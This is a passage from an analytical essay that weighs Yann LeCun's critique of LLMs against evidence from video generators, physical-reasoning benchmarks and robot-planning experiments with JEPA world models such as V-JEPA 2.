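When x is 0.5, the best guess is about 0.06 if σ is 3, close to the grass, and 0.96 if σ is 0.5, almost on the right-hand road. The network averages the roads only while there is too much noise to tell which one the car took. As the noise shrinks, each step moves the sample closer to one road. Token generators also avoid the average because they draw each token at random.

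This defeats the version of LeCun's objection that rests on the number of possible frames, because a generator can draw samples without listing the probabilities. In Fridman's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, Hassabis makes a related point about Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and proteins, which have about 10³⁰⁰ possible structures. He says there are far too many to check one by one, but neural networks can handle both problems because the solutions have structure. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he suggests that classical computers could perhaps simulate or learn most natural systems for the same reason. LeCun agrees about the structure but notes that the protein models are specialized, and their success doesn't show that one network can learn everything in a video this way.

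LeCun's other objection, that generators waste effort on detail, still stands, as does his reply when OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in February 2024. He argued that a generator only has to produce one of many plausible videos to succeed, which is much easier than predicting what a particular action will cause.

In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the video generator Veo 3 on tasks they had not trained it for. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and had it generate a video of the solution. They examined more than 18,000 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged informally and seven that they scored. Veo 3 solved 78 percent of mazes on a five-by-five grid in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14 percent for its predecessor, Veo 2.

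A maze has few right answers, so a video can look plausible and still be wrong. Giving Veo 3 ten attempts helps a lot, but in practice someone or something has to pick out the good one. Veo 3 also passes instructions through a language model that rewrites them, and that model could have solved some of the puzzles. But Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model on its own could not reliably solve several of the main tasks from the image, including mazes, so the rewriting can't fully explain Veo 3's results.

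Hassabis told Fridman that five or ten years earlier he would have said a system probably had to act in the world to learn intuitive physics. Veo 3's handling of liquids, materials and light persuaded him that passive observation can be enough, which he found "pretty surprising". His evidence was clips of about eight seconds that look right at least at a glance, which is a weak test of physics. He didn't yet call Veo a world model, but said that videos a person could step into and move around in would be a step toward one.

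Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025, generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it, and the user can explore the scene for a few minutes. It predicts the next frame from the current scene and the user's action, so it roughly fits LeCun's definition of a world model, even though it produces every pixel.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, surveyed 200 papers on world models up to June 2026 and compared the models with conventional simulators. They found that, for interaction and control, the models could already replace a simulator in some settings. But objects still appear or vanish without cause, the geometry drifts over long runs, and the same action can have different visible consequences at different times. This last fault is especially bad for planning, because when a planner compares two actions, the difference in outcome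 may come from the sampling rather than the actions. Wang and colleagues attribute these faults to the models sampling from patterns in their training data instead of solving equations of motion.

The survey also found that only 6 of 163 systems let a program look up the state of an object, such as its position or mass, while the simulation runs. Otherwise, a robot has to work out where a cup will be from the generated pictures. A JEPA doesn't solve this by itself, since its representation is also a list of unlabeled numbers. The survey includes only five JEPA systems, partly because it left out models that learn representations without actions, so it can't settle which approach is better.

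### The claims of 2022, four years later

Several of the claims from 2022 have failed. Browning and LeCun wrote that LLMs have "the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph", and that they are easy to trick by being inconsistent every few minutes. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. No system could do this while remembering only a paragraph. A different claim about memory has held up better. Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* quotes LeCun as saying in 2024 that LLMs lack "persistent memory". A long input lets a model consult what happened earlier in a task, but its network doesn't keep learning from it, and Hassabis lists the same gap.

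Browning and LeCun also wrote that an LLM can explain long division without being able to perform it. Current models can do both. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were poor at multi-step reasoning when they had to do it silently but quite good at it when they could "think out loud". People also do long division on paper. The failure Browning and LeCun described therefore had more to do with how people used the models than with a divide between explaining and doing.

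In his most quoted example, from early 2022, LeCun described an object on a table that moves with the table when someone pushes it. He said that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By 2023, chatbots trained on text were correctly answering that the object would move.

LeCun wrote in the position paper that LLMs can perform only "very limited forms of reasoning", and according to Slashdot he still held in 2024 that they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". The clearest counterexample comes from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, Anthropic published a faster algorithm that refutes this assumption,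 and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human input, which is reasoning on any ordinary definition.

### LeCun's replies

LeCun now says that we should expect LLMs to succeed at code and mathematics. According to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆*, 2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs do well at these tasks because they involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He similarly told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that next-token prediction works because symbols are discrete and compressible.

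This explanation fits his theory, but he adopted it late. Mathematics was just as discrete in 2024, when he still counted it among the weaknesses of LLMs. And if the proof of an unsolved problem were a predictable sequence in any useful sense, someone would have predicted it earlier. LeCun gave Manyika a better explanation, which is that a system can learn from its own attempts at proofs and programs because a computer can check them. METR's report complicates this a little because it found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though none of these tasks were physical.

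LeCun defends the table example by saying that answering a question about a table differs from predicting what a table does. That is true, and it agrees with his and Browning's view that tests in words measure competence in language. A model might answer correctly in words and still generate a video in which the cup stays behind, hanging in the air. But he originally claimed that the fact wasn't in text to be learned, and the models learned it. His defense replaces that failed claim with a different one, which needs evidence from video and robots.

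The last reply is about definitions. LeCun told Manyika that systems which search among candidate answers are "no longer pure LLMs". He has a point, since he had said in 2022 that machines would have to search, and developers later added search and a great deal of reinforcement learning. He deserves credit for that part of the prediction.

LeCun was wrong about how much developers would have to replace. Their systems still write tokens instead of searching in a representation space, and they usually start from a network trained to predict the next token. Many reasoning models answer without a second network to choose among candidates. They write one long chain of reasoning in which they try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and reinforcement learning made them good at this.

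So the reply does change LeCun's claim, at least when he uses it to defend his forecasts. At Davos he called the AI industry "completely LLM-pilled", which makes sense only if the industry's current systems count as LLMs. If they do, the proofs and programs they produce are evidence against what he said about LLMs and reasoning. Otherwise, his claims about pure LLMs may be correct, but they are no longer forecasts of where the industry's systems will stop improving.

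## What tests of physical understanding and planning show

LeCun expects the industry's models to struggle most with the physical world, so tests of physical understanding and robot control bear directly on his argument. The two sides disagree on whether multimodal models grasp everyday physics, whether a network learns physics better by predicting representations, and whether that training also makes it better at planning and acting.

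### Do multimodal models grasp everyday physics?

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs and silent video clips that people understand at a glance, with questions such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. For *DominoBench*, Ferrara (2026) drew chain reactions of balls, seesaws and dominoes and asked models which people in the drawing would die. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models on 141,000 multiple-choice questions about simulated objects in realistic scenes, though the two commercial models answered only a sample. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced CausalPhys, a benchmark of about 3,000 questions on causes and effects in pictures and videos.

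| Benchmark | Newest models tested | Score | Guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | best 53.6% | near 0% | 93.1% |
| DominoBench (the person whose fate is in doubt) | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 | best 75% | 50% | – |
| NewtPhys | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 | mostly 25–35% | 25% | – |
| CausalPhys | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | best 59% | about 30% | – |

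Only the first of these has a human score for comparison, and the gap is large. It may be somewhat exaggerated, because Guo and colleagues kept only the questions on which all their reviewers agreed, 15 percent of those written. The gap is also shrinking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 percent, Opus 5 scored 30.5 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6 percent. These gains are evidence that this family of models is still improving at physical and social common sense. They don't show that scale alone is enough, because the developers changed more than size between versions.

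Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. The model misread something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, in 53 percent of them. It failed to infer something hidden in 41 percent, and reasoned badly from correct facts in only 5 percent. Claude Fable 5.1's score on a subset of the questions rose from 41 to 58 percent when it could crop and enlarge the pictures with software tools. But across the models tested with tools, errors about depth fell only from 102 to 101. People can infer depth from the same flat photographs without tools, and LeCun hopes a network will pick up this kind of knowledge by predicting video.

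DominoBench points to a different weakness. Each drawing has a twin in which one quantity differs slightly, such as the width of a seesaw's counterweight, and the difference decides whether one person lives. A model that gives the same answer for both twins is right about that person exactly half the time. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were right 75 percent of the time, but they predicted everyone's fate correctly in both drawings for only about 40 percent of the pairs. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 61 and 16 percent.

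Ferrara then tried to find out what the models were missing. Replacing the drawing with exact coordinates barely helped. Three Claude models scored 57 to 59 percent with the drawing and 60 to 64 percent with the coordinates. Pointing out the deciding step usually helped little too. But when Ferrara wrote out the necessary calculation, including speeds that a still picture can't show, the leading models got 80 to 92 percent right. So they could finish the calculation but seldom came up with it themselves.

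LeCun could take this as evidence that the models have no internal simulation. But the test is harsh, because every scene is close to a tipping point, where people might also guess wrong, and Ferrara did not test any people. The models also could not run code. Claude Opus 5.5, which did badly on the test, wrote most of the code that generates the scenes, runs them through a physics engine and labels the outcomes. A model with access to such a simulator could use it to get many of the answers, if it read the scene accurately enough to set up the simulation. That would be useful to a robot, but it would not be the fast intuition LeCun has in mind.

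NewtPhys is weaker evidence about everyday physics, since many of its questions are about quantities such as density or stiffness, which most people couldn't estimate either. Its questions about hidden objects are more relevant. The largest open model of each family averaged 27 percent on them, barely above chance, although the eleven best open models reached about 45 percent. Cavada and colleagues also found that 12 of 31 models did better when the object in question was covered up. These models evidently relied on what they had learned from text, such as the usual mass of a board game. Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoPhyBench*, likewise found that leading commercial models often predict the outcome of a physical event correctly without seeing the video. Humanity's Sixth Sense has less of a problem with this, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6 percent on it without the pictures.

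CausalPhys includes no recent models, but Tang and colleagues also used it in a training experiment. The models' explanations mentioned about 70 percent of the relevant objects but only 20 to 30 percent of the causal relations between them. When they fine-tuned a small model on explanations that stated these relations, its accuracy rose from 53 to 71 percent. It also gained four points on a separate physics benchmark without further training. The model still learned by predicting tokens, so better data can fix part of the problem without a new method. Training on the answers alone raised accuracy to 68 percent, but the explanations then covered fewer than half as many of the causal relations as before, so a model can score higher on such a test while explaining the physics less well.

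None of the four benchmarks compares these models with a JEPA, which cannot answer questions in words by itself. Assran and colleagues had to connect V-JEPA 2 to a language model to get answers from it. The combined system, with about eight billion parameters, outperformed others of its size on several tests of video understanding and scored 84 percent on one of them, PerceptionTest. This suggests that V-JEPA 2 learned useful information from video without captions, but the language model also contributed to the result.

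### Does predicting representations teach physics better?

Researchers can test a JEPA without words by borrowing a method from infant research. Psychologists show babies a possible event and an impossible one. If a baby looks longer at the impossible event, that suggests the event violated the baby's expectations. In one common setup, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out on the other side or never reappears. The two scenes are otherwise identical, so the baby has nothing else to react to.

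Tests of a JEPA use prediction error in place of looking time. This error, called surprise, is the distance between the representation the network predicts for the rest of a clip and the actual one. The network gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing scores 50 percent. It needs no further training and no definition of "impossible".

Garrido, LeCun and colleagues applied the method to V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). V-JEPA distinguished possible clips from impossible ones well above chance, while models that predict pixels and multimodal LLMs performed closer to chance. Even versions of V-JEPA trained on only one week of unique video performed above chance. The gap between V-JEPA and the pixel predictors is the most direct support for LeCun's claim that the choice of what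 to predict matters, since both learned from video.

The comparison is not entirely fair, however. A multimodal LLM has no comparable measure of surprise, so it has to be tested through its written answers. A pixel predictor has such a measure in its prediction error, but that error includes every mismatch in texture and lighting, which can outweigh the error from a missing ball. LeCun would reply that this is the problem with predicting pixels. But if the network predicts the ball and the total error doesn't show it, the problem could be in the measurement. The multimodal models in the study are also several generations old.

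V-JEPA's advantage shrank on a harder test. IntPhys 2, a 2025 benchmark by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, uses more complex and realistic scenes to test whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their shape, move continuously and not pass through one another. People were almost always right, while most models, including V-JEPA, scored at or close to chance. In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that asking a model to judge whether a scene is possible tests only shallow intuition, not an understanding of causes. But V-JEPA is supposed to have learned that shallow intuition, so its low score still counts against it. Predicting representations may help a network learn physics in simple scenes, but so far no network trained this way has acquired an infant's physical expectations.

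Maes and colleagues ran an easier surprise test on LeWorldModel in three simulated environments. The model's surprise rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to a new position. It rose less when an object suddenly changed color, and that increase was not statistically significant. A model meant to push blocks around can reasonably discard their color. However, reconstructions from its representations blurred the angle of the robot's gripper, which is less reassuring because a robot may need that detail to grasp something.

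Researchers can also test what a model has learned by training a small network to extract particular facts from its representations. In such tests, V-JEPA 2 identified the action in videos of people handling objects 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the best rival encoder tested in the same way. In kitchen videos, its top five predictions of what a person would do one second later included the right action in 40 percent of cases, averaged over types of action. The previous best system, built on a language model with eight billion parameters, reached 28 percent. However, the rivals had trained on different data, and Assran and colleagues had selected many of V-JEPA 2's training videos for their similarity to the training sets of tests like these.

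Cavada and colleagues ran a similar test on ten image networks, reading off collisions and the direction of gravity. They tested no JEPA, but they did test MAE, which learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches, and DINO, which learns to give different views of one image matching representations. MAE's average error for the direction of gravity was 46 degrees and DINO's was 14, a difference LeCun would expect. But CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, did best, with an error of 11 degrees. SigLIP, which learns in much the same way, was off by 42 degrees. Because two such similar methods differed so much, the gap between MAE and DINO can't be attributed to pixel prediction alone.

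### Does it plan and act better?

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot arm video, together with the arm's movements. The clips included failed attempts and had no task labels. They used this model to control arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

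The researchers compared V-JEPA 2 with two other systems. Octo is a robot policy, a network that takes camera images and a goal and outputs actions without predicting their results. Cosmos is a video generator from Nvidia. The researchers adapted it to predict the effects of the arm's movements and used it for planning in the same way as V-JEPA 2. Each system had ten attempts per task in each laboratory where it ran, and Cosmos ran only in the second.

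| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 also planned much faster than Cosmos. It took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took four minutes and considered only a tenth as many candidates. Picking up an object and placing it took up to 18 actions, which comes to about five minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos. This difference supports LeCun's argument that generating every detail is wasteful, since a planner has to make thousands of predictions and doesn't need a complete picture of each.

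The success rates are weaker evidence about which method is better. Cosmos might have done better with as many candidates as V-JEPA 2, and Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. The two planners also measured the distance to the goal in different representations, so the Cosmos planner may have predicted the outcome well but measured its distance from the goal poorly. The comparison also leaves out the Dreamer models, which Wang and colleagues describe as predicting in a compact representation that can be decoded back into images. Such models could have much of V-JEPA 2's speed and still reconstruct images.

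Octo is a 2024 model with fewer than 100 million parameters, while V-JEPA 2's encoder alone has a billion. But Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings, and V-JEPA 2's predictor from 23,000. With 20 attempts per task, a success rate of 65 percent is consistent with a true rate from about 43 to 82 percent. Oddly, V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though the first task includes the second. This makes the scores for different tasks hard to compare.

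V-JEPA 2 had other limits. Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the model must infer from the image which way the arm will move. It also needed pictures of intermediate stages, because its predictions become less accurate further into the future while the number of possible plans grows exponentially. People at home would want to instruct the robot in words, and Assran and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a language model to allow this.

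LeWorldModel, which has 15 million parameters, plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Both systems predict representations rather than video, and LeWorldModel is faster mainly because it uses about 200 times fewer tokens per image. In simulation, it beat DINO-WM at pushing a block into position, but did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions and worse still at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian penalty is poorly suited to such a simple environment.

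The stronger competitors are robot policies built on multimodal models. In *Vision-Predictor-Action*, Lee (2026) cites rates of one to five actions per second for RT-2, an early Google policy of this kind. V-JEPA 2 would need 16 seconds per action, though on different hardware. Newer policies produce many movements at once and run faster than RT-2. They learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they need many more robot recordings than V-JEPA 2 did, and they don't check a plan by predicting its outcome. No experiment described here compares V-JEPA 2 with the best of these policies on the same tasks.

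Some robot builders now combine the two approaches. Lee describes VLA-JEPA, which trains a JEPA-style world model as part of a policy built on a multimodal model, and JEPA-VLA, which feeds a video JEPA's representations into existing policies. Lee's own system drops the large language model and uses a small JEPA to predict the next state. It needs 10 to 14 milliseconds per decision on an Apple laptop chip, but it succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts at ten long simulated tasks, a lower rate than existing policies achieve. Wang and colleagues see the same mixing across world-model research.

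LeCun's own test cases, such as a household robot that can clear a dinner table, are less controlled than these benchmarks. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed π0.5, a policy built on a multimodal model, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It made frequent mistakes, so it was not the dependable helper LeCun asks for, but it came closer than V-JEPA 2, which moved a cup or a box toward a goal that someone had photographed in advance.

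His other test case is driving. LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that nobody has built a car that can learn as quickly and then drive anywhere. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, first in Phoenix and later in other American cities. Its cars keep to set areas and rely on laser sensors, detailed maps and millions of miles of driving. Machines can therefore drive without learning as people do, so LeCun's example is stronger as a criticism of how much data and engineering they need.
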